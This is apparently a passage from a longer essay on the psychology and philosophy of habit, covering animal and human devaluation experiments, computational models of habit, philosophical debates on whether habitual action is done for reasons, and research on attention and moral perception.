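Brain lesions provide evidence of a real difference between habits and the pursuit of goals. Daw and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press a lever fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect, so that even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want.

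An agent could show both habitual and goal-directed behaviour without two wholly separate systems. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated robot in which one network produces both kinds of action from an input they call an intention. For habitual behaviour, the robot draws the intention from a fixed probability distribution that ignores goals. For goal-directed behaviour, it adjusts the distribution to make a desired observation more likely. Training penalises the robot when the two distributions differ too much, which lets it use skills it learned as habits to reach goals it never trained on. The robot's habitual and goal-directed actions therefore depend on different information but are produced by mostly the same system.

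### The search for habits in people

De Wit and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues that was, until recently, the main evidence that practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they'd had enough of it. In the test that followed, the three-day group distinguished less than the one-day group between the snack they still wanted and the one they didn't. Brain scans also showed that activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, increased with practice.

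De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to make habits stronger by giving people more practice.

| Experiment | What people worked for | Practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Avoiding an electric shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | Avoiding a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | Points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 3A and 3B | Snacks, as in Tricomi's experiment | 1 or 3 days |

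In experiment 1A, 74 students learned to press a pedal whenever a signal warned of a shock to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. On average, people reduced their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other, and extra practice did not significantly change this difference. The other four experiments also failed to show that practice strengthened habits. In the last one, people pressed about 2,100 times on average if they trained for one day and about 11,400 times if they trained for three, yet both groups cut back equally on pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. The group that trained longer did report that they more often pressed without having to remember to.

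People may still have habits despite these failures. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes they no longer valued. Most of the tasks also offered a choice between two responses, which helps to keep rats goal-directed. Tricomi's participants had trained inside a noisy brain scanner, where stress may have made planning harder.

A smaller difference, in the instructions, might matter more. Tricomi's participants heard only on their first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more snacks, so the one-day group heard this on the day of the test and the three-day group heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect the difference is minor, but it leaves open whether Tricomi's three-day group had formed stronger habits or had just forgotten that they could stop.

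More generally, the devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, since either can make a person keep pressing. De Wit and colleagues think this affects studies of obsessive–compulsive disorder, in which patients often keep responding after devaluation. These patients may have ordinary habits but more trouble overriding them.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested whether habits show up when people have too little time to override them. Participants learned which key to press for each of several symbols and practised for days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. Given time, people pressed the new keys correctly. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those who had practised a lot often pressed the old ones. This suggests that practice does create habits in people, and that the usual tests don't detect them because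 people have time to correct themselves. But these habits persist much more briefly than a rat's, since someone who presses the old key when rushed may be able to respond to the change half a second later.

Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) had people play a phone game in their daily lives and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a way to produce inflexible responding in about an hour. Its first experiment had to exclude around half the participants, and a revised version excluded about 30%.

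In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people learn habitual sequences of actions while pursuing goals that sometimes agreed with the next action in the sequence and sometimes conflicted with it. The task measures habit and goal pursuit at the same time, so it can help to distinguish a strong habit from poor planning. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) found that brain activity differed between the two kinds of control in the posterior putamen, the region Tricomi had identified.

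Researchers can now produce habit-like behaviour in people, but still disagree about how much practice contributes to it. They also don't know how closely these results match everyday habits, and the 2025 experiments have not yet been compared with people's habits outside the laboratory. A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues mention comes closer to ordinary life. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but the same habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. The cinema setting seems to have kept them eating even though they had much less reason to eat stale popcorn.

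### Habits that choose goals

In the cases discussed so far, habit competes with planning over which action to take. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) points out that they can also cooperate. A commuter might check the traffic reports out of habit before leaving work and then use them to plan her route home.

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. This would save a lot of thought, because a person has far more possible goals than she could compare, while planning how to reach one of them may be manageable.

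They tested the idea with a game in which people chose actions that usually led to one of two coloured screens, where they could win points. More than one action led to each colour. Occasionally an action led to a third colour instead. Suppose a player chooses action 1, which usually leads to blue, but she lands on green and wins. In the next round she can't choose action 1 again. She has to choose between action 2, which usually leads to blue, and action 3, which usually leads to red. The win on green could affect her choice in different ways:

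- If she plans, it should make no difference. The win is no evidence that blue pays better than red, and she is as likely to land on green from either action.
- If she stores values only for actions, it should also make no difference, because only action 1 led to the win.
- If she stores a value for pursuing blue, the win will raise it, and she will favour action 2.

People tended to return to the goal they had been pursuing when they won, even though they had to use a different action to pursue it. So they seem to have learned by habit which goal to pursue while remaining flexible about how to reach it.

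The belief–desire model can still explain why the player chooses action 2: she wants to reach blue and believes that action 2 will take her there. But she wants to reach blue because she won some points on green, which doesn't count in favour of blue. If that is right, showing that an action served a goal doesn't rule out habit, because habit may have supplied the goal. Lindqvist might start each assessment by trying to find out what has changed since the morning, and be very inventive about how she does it, without having weighed that aim against any other. Reaching a blue screen is a small and temporary goal, so the experiment doesn't show that people choose larger, lasting goals such as careers this way.

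### Whether habits store values

In Daw and colleagues' theory, habits are stored values, but the evidence for this is mixed. Much of the human research uses a game in which players choose between two spaceships. Each flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other's 30% of the time, and aliens on each planet may hand out treasure. Suppose a player wins treasure after her spaceship takes her to the less likely planet. If she relies on stored values, she will tend to choose the same spaceship again, but if she plans, she will tend to choose the other one, since it is more likely to take her back to that planet. Kool and colleagues report that people mix the two, and that they hardly plan at all when they also have to hold numbers in mind.

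If stored values were habits, people who rely on them in this game should also persist after devaluation. But in two studies that de Wit and colleagues cite, sensitivity to devaluation increased with how much people planned in the game and was unrelated to how much they relied on stored values. In the phone study, learning from stored values was associated with being goal-directed, which is even harder to reconcile with the theory.

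Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits store no values at all. An action becomes habitual because the agent has done it often in a given situation, whether or not it led to anything good. In simplified form, their rule is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + β [ c − H(s, a) ],

where H is the strength of the habit, β is a learning rate, and c is 1 if the agent has just done a in situation s and 0 if it has done something else. With β = 0.1 and a starting strength of 0, ten repetitions in a row bring H to about 0.65 and thirty bring it to about 0.96. The reward r does not appear in the rule, so these numbers would be the same for delicious food and for no food.

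This model also produces insensitivity to devaluation. It accounts for rats that keep pressing when food arrives just as often without pressing, and for the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice for no apparent benefit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that it fits William James's 1890 account of habit better than the stored-value theory does. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) supports part of the model. It found that people became more likely to repeat action sequences they had performed before, independently of the rewards, and that this reduced the influence of their goals.

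Habits are easier to reduce to desires if they store values than if they only record how often someone has done something. A stored value is at least an estimate of how good an action is, and Davidson's category of pro attitudes is broad enough that it might include such an estimate. A record of how often someone has done something is much harder to describe as an attitude in favour of doing it. Goals would still matter to how the habit started. A rat presses the lever the first few hundred times because it wants food, so its goal determines what it repeats, even if the habit stores no information about the food.

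### Whether habits are driven by goals

The social psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that habits are goal-driven, like other behaviour. On their view, a habitual act is a well-practised means to a goal, and practice has only removed the need to think about the connection. One of their examples, which Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) take up in a reply, is a professor who heads for the door he has used for years to enter his office building, even though he knows that door recently closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he goes to another door.

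Kruglanski and Szumowska can say that the professor was trying to get to his office throughout. Wood and colleagues reply that the familiar surroundings triggered his usual route, and that he began consciously pursuing his goal when he reached the barrier. They define habits as responses that a context cues directly, and note that the answer depends on that definition.

The two sides can agree about a good deal here. The professor had a goal, and his habit usually served it. But his goal of reaching the office doesn't explain why he went to the closed door, since he knew that it was closed and the same goal gave him a reason to use another. One could say that his knowledge wasn't on his mind. That is probably true, but then something has to explain why the old route guided him when a fact he knew did not, and the obvious candidate is the habit. (Whether he walked to the closed door *for a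 reason* is a further question.)

Kruglanski and Szumowska's view is harder to dismiss in laboratory studies. A person who keeps pressing a key for a snack she no longer wants may be bored, or may think that the experimenter would like her to continue. Devaluing the snack removes one reason to press but leaves the others in place. How unpleasant the outcome becomes also matters. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that strong devaluation disrupts actions that a cue would otherwise prompt. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that people intervene in a habit when they expect doing so to be worth the effort.

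There is good evidence that people plan more when it is worth the effort. In experiments that Kool and colleagues describe, some rounds of a game were worth five times as much as others. People planned more in the valuable rounds, but only in the version of the game where planning earned them more. So people's goals can influence how often they rely on habit, even if those goals don't affect the habit itself.

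## Whether acting from habit is acting for a reason

The professor who walks to the closed door wants to reach his office, but he knows that this door won't get him there. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like him acts for a reason. If he does, habit may be just another way of responding to reasons. If he doesn't, then either much of what people do from habit isn't intentional, or people can act intentionally without a reason.

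### The claim that intentional action aims at some good

Joseph Raz held that people act intentionally only if they see some value in what they are doing, a view philosophers call the guise of the good. Owens (2017) describes this view in *Habitual Agency* and argues against it. According to Raz, an agent's beliefs about an action lead her to do it and guide her while she does it, which suggests that she approves of it in some respect, though not necessarily overall. Someone who reads a mystery novel when she thinks she should be working still sees something good in reading.

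Owens calls anyone who thinks that an action makes sense only if some apparent reason recommends it a "rationalist". This view explains why some behaviour is baffling. Owens imagines a man who eats sawdust because he craves it. The man doesn't think that sawdust is tasty or nutritious, and he doesn't expect to enjoy it or even to relieve the craving. The craving explains what he does, but his eating still makes no sense, and Raz would doubt that it is intentional.

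His argument against the rationalist runs as follows:

1. If intentional action requires seeing some good in the particular act, then nobody acts intentionally while seeing nothing good in what they are doing.
2. Some people who act from habit see nothing good in what they are doing.
3. Some of those people act intentionally all the same.
4. So intentional action does not require seeing some good in the particular act.

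Two examples support the premises about habit. Chris walks to a beach that his friends have recommended, wearing his swimming trunks as usual, and finds most people there sunbathing naked. Deciding whether to undress, he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. At a party, the author of a book Sarah has just read asks her about a chapter she disliked. A lie would spare his feelings, but she thinks "I'm no liar" and tactfully tells him that she had reservations.

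Chris may be proud of his body and expect no embarrassment. Sarah's honesty will hurt the author, do nothing for his book and perhaps damage her own career. Yet both know what they are doing and choose to do it. Owens distinguishes choosing, which takes some thought about what to do, from deliberating about what one ought to do. A person facing a row of identical chocolate bars can choose the one on the right without judging that she ought to take it. Chris and Sarah also choose without deliberating. Because they choose, their habits differ from the automatic routine of probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue.

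A rationalist will look for some good that Chris might have seen in keeping his trunks on, such as averting a social disaster. But the possibility of some good can't be enough, since some good might come of eating sawdust too. Perhaps Chris thinks that following his habits saves time and effort. Owens replies that if Chris kept his trunks on for that reason, he wouldn't be acting from habit. This reply depends on how one defines habit, and Owens admits that people rarely act from habit alone. He thinks it is much clearer that Chris acts intentionally than that Chris sees any good in what he does, though he doesn't try to prove that nothing could be said for it.

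### Complying with a reason and conforming to one

The rationalist could give up the idea that Chris must be aware of a reason. Raz distinguished complying with a reason, which means acting because one is aware of it, from conforming to a reason, which only means doing what it is a reason to do. Someone who always follows a wise parent's advice conforms to the parent's reasons without knowing what they are. Similarly, Chris's habit may spare him much deliberation and keep him dressed where undressing would be a bad idea. If undressing today would weaken the habit, he has a reason to keep his trunks on, and he conforms to it without thinking about it.

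Owens tests this on the man eating sawdust. Suppose a vitamin deficiency causes the craving and sawdust happens to relieve the deficiency. The man then conforms to a good reason, and not by accident, but his eating makes no more sense than before. Suppose instead that he wrongly believes sawdust will do him good. His eating then makes sense, although there is no reason for him to conform to. So conforming to a reason is neither sufficient nor necessary for an action to make sense.

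### Habits and policies

A more promising reply considers both the agent's own view and the benefits of her disposition. Owens accepts this kind of explanation for policies. Suppose a woman adopts a policy of running every morning because she thinks it will add five years to her life. On a wet morning, it makes sense for her to run simply because that is her policy, since people benefit from sticking to their decisions without reopening them. Then she learns that running is more likely to give her a seizure. Owens argues that if she still runs just because it is her policy, her running no longer makes sense, and the policy works more like a hypnotic suggestion.

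A habit can also grow out of actions done for different reasons. A man walks on Monday because he needs exercise, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to get away from a family row. By Friday he is in the habit of walking every day. His reasons might even have conflicted, such as pleasing his parents one day and defying them the next. He never adopted the habit itself for a reason, so he can't undermine it by finding out that such a reason has gone. Owens concludes that if it ever made sense for him to walk purely from habit, it may still make sense when he knows that none of his earlier reasons apply.

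He thinks only some habits can make sense of an action. Sarah's honesty makes sense only as long as she doesn't judge truthfulness worthless. She needn't think about its value at the party, but she must be someone who would stop and deliberate if she came to believe it had none. She must also value truthfulness for its own sake, because valuing it only for its usual good effects would not make sense of telling a truth that she knows will have no good effects. Similarly, Chris may think it good in itself to be someone who keeps to a custom of dressing in public, even though the custom will survive whatever he does today.

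This makes the account narrower than it first seems. Okafor still reaches for patients' wrists although the new monitors are accurate. Owens can make sense of this if she thinks that a good nurse examines patients with her own hands, but not if she valued the habit only for its accurate readings and realises that it no longer serves any purpose. People probably value many everyday habits, such as taking a certain route to work, only for their results.

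A rationalist can also question whether the habit's value can be separated from the act's. If honesty is good in itself, an honest answer seems good at least as an example of it, and then Sarah does see some good in what she says. Owens denies that the value carries over. On his view, she doesn't reason from the value of honesty to the value of this remark, because her habit keeps her from deliberating about the remark at all. This is coherent, but "I'm no liar" sounds very much like the thought of someone who sees something bad in lying to this author. Chris's case has the opposite weakness. He plausibly sees nothing good in keeping his trunks on, but it is harder to believe that he values the habit for its own sake.

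### Familiarity as a reason

Another way to defend the rationalist is to find a reason that accompanies every habit. Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, proposes that this reason is familiarity. For example, Bert usually has lunch at Default Diner. He knows what to expect there, so he has some reason to go, even if he has stronger reasons to go elsewhere. Repeating an action makes it familiar as well as habitual. Hornett therefore defines a habit as a tendency to do something for the reason that it is familiar, and holds that a feeling of familiarity makes the person aware of this reason.

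The proposal neatly explains why people take out their own keys at a friend's front door, because doing so feels familiar there, although it isn't. It could also supply the reason Chris seemed to lack, since he may feel more at home in his trunks on a strange beach. It works less well for Sarah, who is used to telling the truth but would hardly deserve credit for honesty if that were why she told it.

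Familiarity is also a weak reason when someone knows the alternatives well. A commuter who has driven two routes hundreds of times each, but now takes one from habit, knows what to expect from both. Her habit may be as strong as Bert's, but the argument from safety gives her much less reason to follow it. If Hornett is right despite this, habits are not separate from reasons, because to have a habit is just to be disposed to act for a certain kind of reason.

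### Rational action without a reason

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, rejects the assumption that every rational action is done for a reason. He thinks Davidson's influence led philosophers to treat deliberated action as the model for all rational action. He defines habitual action as repeated, automatic (done without deliberating or trying) and under the agent's control. Control distinguishes habits from reflexes. A person can't stop her leg from moving when a doctor taps her knee, but habit doesn't excuse a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais.

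Pollard's *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) holds that explaining an action by habit means referring to a pattern of behaviour that the person shows in certain circumstances and that has become automatic through repetition. For instance, a driver misses a turning because she carries straight on out of habit. This explanation doesn't mention a goal, and missing the turning probably didn't serve one. But she was still driving to get somewhere, so habit can add to an explanation by beliefs and desires without replacing it.

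Hornett attacks the claim that habitual action excludes deliberation. In one example, a boss named Clyde has a habit of firing someone whenever he gets angry. One day he loses his temper, thinks briefly about whom to fire, and picks Alex, whom he dislikes most. Habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, and deliberation explains why he fired Alex rather than someone else. Firing Alex was a single action, so Hornett concludes that Clyde did it both from habit and from deliberation. A defender of Pollard could reply that Clyde deliberated about whom to fire but not whether to fire anyone, and that habit explains only the part he didn't deliberate about.

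Even if habit did exclude deliberation, it wouldn't follow that habitual acts are not done for reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, argue that acting for a reason can't always require deliberation. Deliberating is itself something people do, so if it did, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. They hold that acting for a reason is acting on an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. They think these desires are brain states that affect feeling, attention and learning, and commonly cause impulses to act. Since a desire is more than an impulse to act, a habit can move someone without being a desire, and they contrast acting from habit with acting for a reason.

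They use this contrast to explain why people partly excuse addicts. If habit drives some of an addict's behaviour, her desire for the drug is weaker than her behaviour suggests. Critics can object that people often overcome a mere habit, such as a tic, once they notice it, whereas noticing an addiction does little to weaken it. Cruelty also doesn't seem more excusable once it has become habitual. These objections damage the explanation of addiction more than the distinction between habit and desire. The distinction is easier to defend if, as Miller and colleagues propose, habits only record how often someone has done something. If habits stored values instead, they would be more closely connected to the brain's reward system, which Arpaly and Schroeder think is the basis of desire.

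### Slips

The professor's walk to the closed door is a slip, because he intends one thing and, without changing his mind, does something else. In *Out of habit*, Amaya (2020) discusses a fatal slip. On 1 January 2009 Johannes Mehserle, a police officer in Oakland, California, shot and killed Oscar Grant, who was lying face down on a station platform. Mehserle had just warned Grant that he would use his taser. He wore the taser on his left side and his gun on his right, and he had practised drawing the gun for many hours but the taser for only a few. The prosecution argued that he had shot Grant intentionally, and the defence argued that he had confused the two weapons. The court convicted him of manslaughter.

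Amaya accepts that Mehserle confused the weapons but does not treat it as an excuse. Much of what Mehserle did fitted his intention to use the taser. He moved back, which helps a taser work, and pulled the trigger once, although police officers train to fire a gun two or three times. But he drew from his right side, as he had practised, even though he knew the taser was on his left. Amaya concludes that habits can guide people in carrying out their intentions, a role that the belief–desire model gives to beliefs.

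Felletti instead uses slips to argue that intentions do not cause habitual actions at all. Mehserle's case fits Amaya's view better, since he followed a routine for subduing a suspect rather than, say, his routine for taking out his wallet. But someone who goes into the bathroom for nail scissors, switches on the light and starts brushing her teeth seems to be following a routine that her intention did not require.

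Whether the professor acts for a reason depends on which of two senses is meant. In one sense, Amaya says, people act for a reason only if they judge, or would judge if they considered it, that their aims and beliefs justify the action. The professor doesn't act for a reason in this sense, because if he considered what he was doing, he would remember that the door is closed. In the other sense, people act for a reason whenever their action comes from a disposition that generally tracks reasons and that they acquired partly because it does. The professor's habit is clearly such a disposition, since he has reached his office by following it for years.

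That sense is close to Raz's idea of conforming to a reason, and it leaves out what the professor thought favored going to that door. He had a motivating reason for walking to the building, such as work to do in his office, but he doesn't seem to have had one for walking to the closed door instead of an open one.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

People can usually say why they did something, even when they did it from habit. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that these explanations are often false. His examples come from three kinds of action that he thinks the belief–desire model can't explain:

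- **Habitual:** A woman comes into the kitchen in the morning, takes down the grinder and starts making coffee. She says that she wanted coffee and knew she had to grind the beans first. According to Carruthers, she had no such goal in mind, even unconsciously. The kitchen triggered the routine.
- **Speeded:** A tennis serve at 125 miles per hour reaches the receiver, about 90 feet away, in half a second. Conscious sight takes almost that long, so the receiver has to start his return before he consciously sees where the ball is going. Afterwards he says that he saw the ball coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court.
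- **Emotion-caused:** A hiker turns and runs when a bear appears. He says that he wanted to get to safety, but fear produced an urge to run before he could form any plan.

Carruthers thinks that people explain their own behaviour with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, and that this faculty automatically attributes beliefs and desires. In *Which actions?*, he suggests that this is partly why philosophers have neglected such actions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he grants that the belief–desire model gets much right about decisions, but says it overlooks how often they depend on pleasure and displeasure.

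The timing in the tennis example rules out a conscious decision about this particular ball, but the player could have decided before the serve to return whatever came. The example is also limited as evidence about habit because it involves skill, which is different. The philosopher Christos Douskos, whom Amaya cites, says that a skilled person attends to how she is acting, while someone acting from habit doesn't need to.

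The claim about coffee is bolder, because it denies even an unconscious goal. One could test it by telling the woman there is already a fresh pot on the table. If she carried on grinding, that would support Carruthers. If she stopped at once, as people in laboratory tests often do, she might have been pursuing coffee all along, or her wish for coffee might have begun to affect her actions only when she heard about the pot.

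Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, defend habitual agents' explanations in a different way. They draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people acting intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Someone chopping onions can say that she is doing it to make risotto for Christmas dinner. She is expressing her understanding, as she chops, of how this step serves a larger aim, rather than reporting an earlier decision. So the woman in the kitchen can truly say that she is grinding beans to make coffee, even if she never decided to.

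The philosopher Michael Brownstein objects that people often invent reasons for skilled actions. For instance, players who catch an accelerating ball report that it was falling at a constant speed. Kalis and Ometto answer that these players are wrong about physics but not about what they were doing, which was moving to a certain spot to catch the ball.

Kalis and Ometto also criticise philosophers who try to explain habitual acts by unconscious reasons. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the man to fall, but he doesn't let go for a reason. Philosophers usually exclude such cases by requiring that the agent reason about what to do or be aware of her reasons. Kalis and Ometto point out that an agent acting on unconscious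 reasons would do neither.

Carruthers could respond that the hiker would also say, while running, that he was getting away from the bear, and that his readiness to say so doesn't show what made him run. The disagreement is partly about what it means to act for a reason. Carruthers looks for a goal among the causes of the movement. For Anscombe, what people do intentionally depends partly on what they take themselves to be doing. On Anscombe's account, Okafor is taking a patient's pulse to find out how ill he is, and that is a good reason. If asked why she is doing it by hand when the monitor works, she might only be able to say that she always has.

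## Attention and the perception of what is relevant

Okafor can say why she takes a patient's pulse, but it would be odd to ask why she noticed that the man by the door had grey skin. She saw it while crossing the room, and she had nothing to deliberate about until she did. If people's goals and beliefs determine what they notice as well as what they do about it, then the perceptual filter is not a separate layer.

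### Attention as an ordering of mental states

A person has many perceptions, feelings and thoughts at once. In *The Ethics of Attention*, the philosopher Sebastian Watzl proposes that attention is the activity of ordering them by priority. Suppose someone at a concert is listening closely to the drums. Her hearing of the drums comes first, her hearing of the guitar solo second, and her view of the audience lower still. Watzl calls this ordering a priority structure. It ranks only what is in her mind at the time, unlike a priority ordering such as Lindqvist's, which puts the longest wait first on every shift.

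Salience and the listener's own control both change the structure. Watzl describes salience as a pull, and a mental state is salient to the degree that it demands priority, as the sound of a phone does in the middle of the concert. The listener can also decide to go back to the drums, and she can weigh reasons for and against doing so. Watzl holds that she is ordering her mental states the whole time, including when salience affects the order.

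He divides the structure into two tiers, the first containing mental states, such as hearing the drums, and the second containing the things in the world that those states are about, such as the drums. The order on the first tier determines the order on the second, but some detail gets lost. Someone who both watches and listens to rustling leaves has two states on the first tier but only one thing, the leaves, on the second. A headache may occupy her attention without being about anything. The second tier also gives only an order, without exact amounts, so she can attend more to the drums than to the solo but not twice as much.

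Watzl does not define priority in other terms. He thinks people know what it is from the difference between the centre and the edge of their own consciousness. Silins, in *Structuring Mind*, a review of Watzl's 2017 book of that name, finds this unsatisfying. A procrastinator attends to a trivial task while regarding another as more important, and we wouldn't ordinarily say she is giving the trivial task priority. Silins also doubts that people are doing anything when a sudden bang grabs their attention, which may be more like having someone else move one's arm. The procrastinator's case is a problem for Watzl's use of the word "priority", and it also shows that what comes first in a person's attention can differ from what she thinks matters most.

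### Evaluating attention

People often criticise one another's attention. One of Watzl's examples is an employer with an unconscious prejudice who dwells on the strengths in some applicants' CVs and on the weaknesses in others'. A sceptic might object that attention is not open to criticism because it is a set of mechanisms in the brain, and nobody blames a person for how her retina works. Watzl answers that brain processes make attention possible but it is the person who attends, just as it is the person who sees, although seeing also depends on mechanisms.

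The sceptic might add that attention is too varied for any common standard, since it includes staring at a painting, feeling sick and playing football with full concentration. Watzl replies that these are all ways of prioritising some mental states over others, so a standard for attention is a standard for priority structures. To the worry that much attention is involuntary, he replies that people regulate their priorities even when salience strongly influences the result. Silins doubts this, but we can criticise the employer without assuming it. Even if she can't help where her eyes go at a given moment, she could have checked each CV against a list.

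Some standards concern only the second tier. The employer should give due attention to every applicant's strengths, and it doesn't matter whether she does so by rereading the CV or by imagining the applicant at work. Other standards may concern the first tier. Watzl borrows an example from the philosopher Nicolas Bommarito, in which a teenager who has been reading Nietzsche dwells on his parents' help as proof of how weak they are. The teenager attends to the right thing but isn't grateful.

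An instrumentalist would judge attention as a means to the agent's ends. This makes sense for the employer, who wants to hire the best person and is going about it badly, but less sense for modesty. Watzl endorses the suggestion that a modest person's good qualities aren't especially salient to her, even if she sees them accurately. If that is right, attending in this way is part of being modest rather than a means to it.

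### Colours that no longer pay

Psychologists long explained attention in terms of people's current goals and how conspicuous things are. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) describes a third influence, selection history, which is a lasting tendency to attend to things that brought rewards or otherwise mattered in the past. A person may instantly spot a €2 coin on the ground even though it isn't bright and she isn't looking for money.

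Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, tested whether such a tendency persists when it no longer helps. They had 26 people search a display for a red or green circle and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents when the circle was red and 1 cent when it was green. For the other half, the amounts were reversed. After 1,008 rounds, everyone instead had to find the one shape that differed from the rest. That shape was never red or green, and the experimenters told people to ignore colour. *Selection history*, a review of this research, adds that they knew they could no longer win money.

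In half of these later rounds, one of the irrelevant shapes was red or green. This shape slowed people down, especially if its colour had earned them more money earlier. Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 other people after much shorter training with larger rewards, and again when 19 of them came back days later. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Training | No red or green shape | Low-value colour | High-value colour |
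|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 rounds | 665 | 673 | 681 |
| 240 rounds | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| 240 rounds, 4 to 21 days earlier | 614 | 624 | 630 |

People once had a reason to look for red and green. Their attention still went to those colours when they knew the reason had gone, which satisfies the test of insensitivity to lost reasons. The effect is small, though. It delayed people by about 16 milliseconds and didn't make them give more wrong answers. It may also fade. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson and colleagues, 2011), which used distractors that were already conspicuous, the extra distraction from a valuable colour disappeared over several hundred rounds. But *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the effect of reward lasted more than a year.

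### Reward, practice and information

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people kept looking at red and green simply because they had spent a thousand rounds searching for them. They gave ten people the same training for a flat fee of $25. Red and green shapes did not slow these people afterwards, so Anderson and colleagues concluded that the reward was responsible. But ten people is a small sample for detecting a delay of 16 milliseconds.

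A larger experiment suggests that colours can attract attention without any history of payment. Doyle, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-driven attentional capture*, had 120 people search for targets in four colours. Before each search, a signal gave either the target's exact colour or two possible colours. When it gave two, people learned which was correct by seeing the target. When the four colours later appeared on irrelevant shapes, people looked at shapes in the colours that had been informative in about 25% of rounds, at shapes in the other colours in about 23%, and at any given ordinary shape in about 14%. Response times did not differ, so the experiment with ten people, which measured only response times, could have missed such an effect.

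*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* describes another way to separate reward from practice, which Mike Le Pelley and colleagues found. In their design, the colour that signals the reward belongs to a distractor from the start, so people never have to search for it. *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (Le, Watson and Le Pelley, 2024) used this design for a devaluation test like the ones with rats. People won a lemon or a banana by looking quickly at a diamond. One fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10, and the colour of a distractor showed which was on offer. If they looked at the distractor, they lost the fruit. Even so, they looked at the distractor more often when its colour signalled the 500-point fruit.

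The experimenters then told 51 people that both fruits were worth 10 points, and told 55 others that both were worth 500. Everyone could state the new values afterwards. They still looked more at the colour that used to signal the better fruit, even when they could see which fruit they were winning each time. In another experiment, the experimenters swapped the two values. People who only heard about the swap lost most of their preference for the old colour but didn't clearly prefer the new one. Those who also saw which fruits they won came to look more at the colour of the newly valuable fruit, most clearly in their fastest eye movements.

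Le and colleagues suggest that updating one's attention takes effort, and that people make that effort only when one fruit is worth more than the other. But looking at the distractor cancels the fruit, so someone who looks ten times at the newly valuable colour loses 5,000 points, while someone who looks ten times at the other colour loses 100. People who updated their attention therefore switched from a distraction that lost them few points to one that lost them many. Their attention responded to the new values, but not in the way their goal of winning points gave them reason to.

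### Moral attention

Researchers decide what is relevant in these experiments, but outside the laboratory people often have to discover it for themselves. Philosophers have argued that much of moral life consists in discovering what is relevant, and doing so well.

Iris Murdoch's best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and tiresomely juvenile. She always behaves perfectly towards her daughter-in-law, and Murdoch supposes that the young woman has since emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law's behaviour cannot change. But she tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she looks again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful rather than undignified and juvenile.

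Murdoch used the example against the view that morality is only about choices and outward acts. The mother-in-law has done something morally important, though nobody else could have observed it. She chose to look again, but she couldn't simply choose what she would see. Murdoch calls the required kind of attention a "just and loving gaze". Watzl points out that staring at someone would hardly count, so this seems to be a first-tier standard about the manner of attending.

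One could describe the change as a change of belief, since the mother-in-law now believes that the young woman is spontaneous. But she has no new information about what the young woman did. What she has learned concerns herself, and it gave her a reason to distrust her first impression. Her filter therefore responded to reasons, though slowly. (The example also leaves room for self-deception, because someone who badly wants to think well of a relative may see charm where there is only rudeness.)

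Watzl also discusses a case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are on the subway, near a woman carrying heavy shopping. Both are aware of her, but her discomfort is salient only to Joan. Blum thinks that if John is generally like this, he has a defect of character, apart from any effect on what he does. A defender of the belief–desire model can say that Joan cares more about strangers than John does. We could test this by mentioning the woman's discomfort to John. If he jumps up to help, he probably cared all along and failed to notice it. If he shrugs, he may have failed to notice because he doesn't care.

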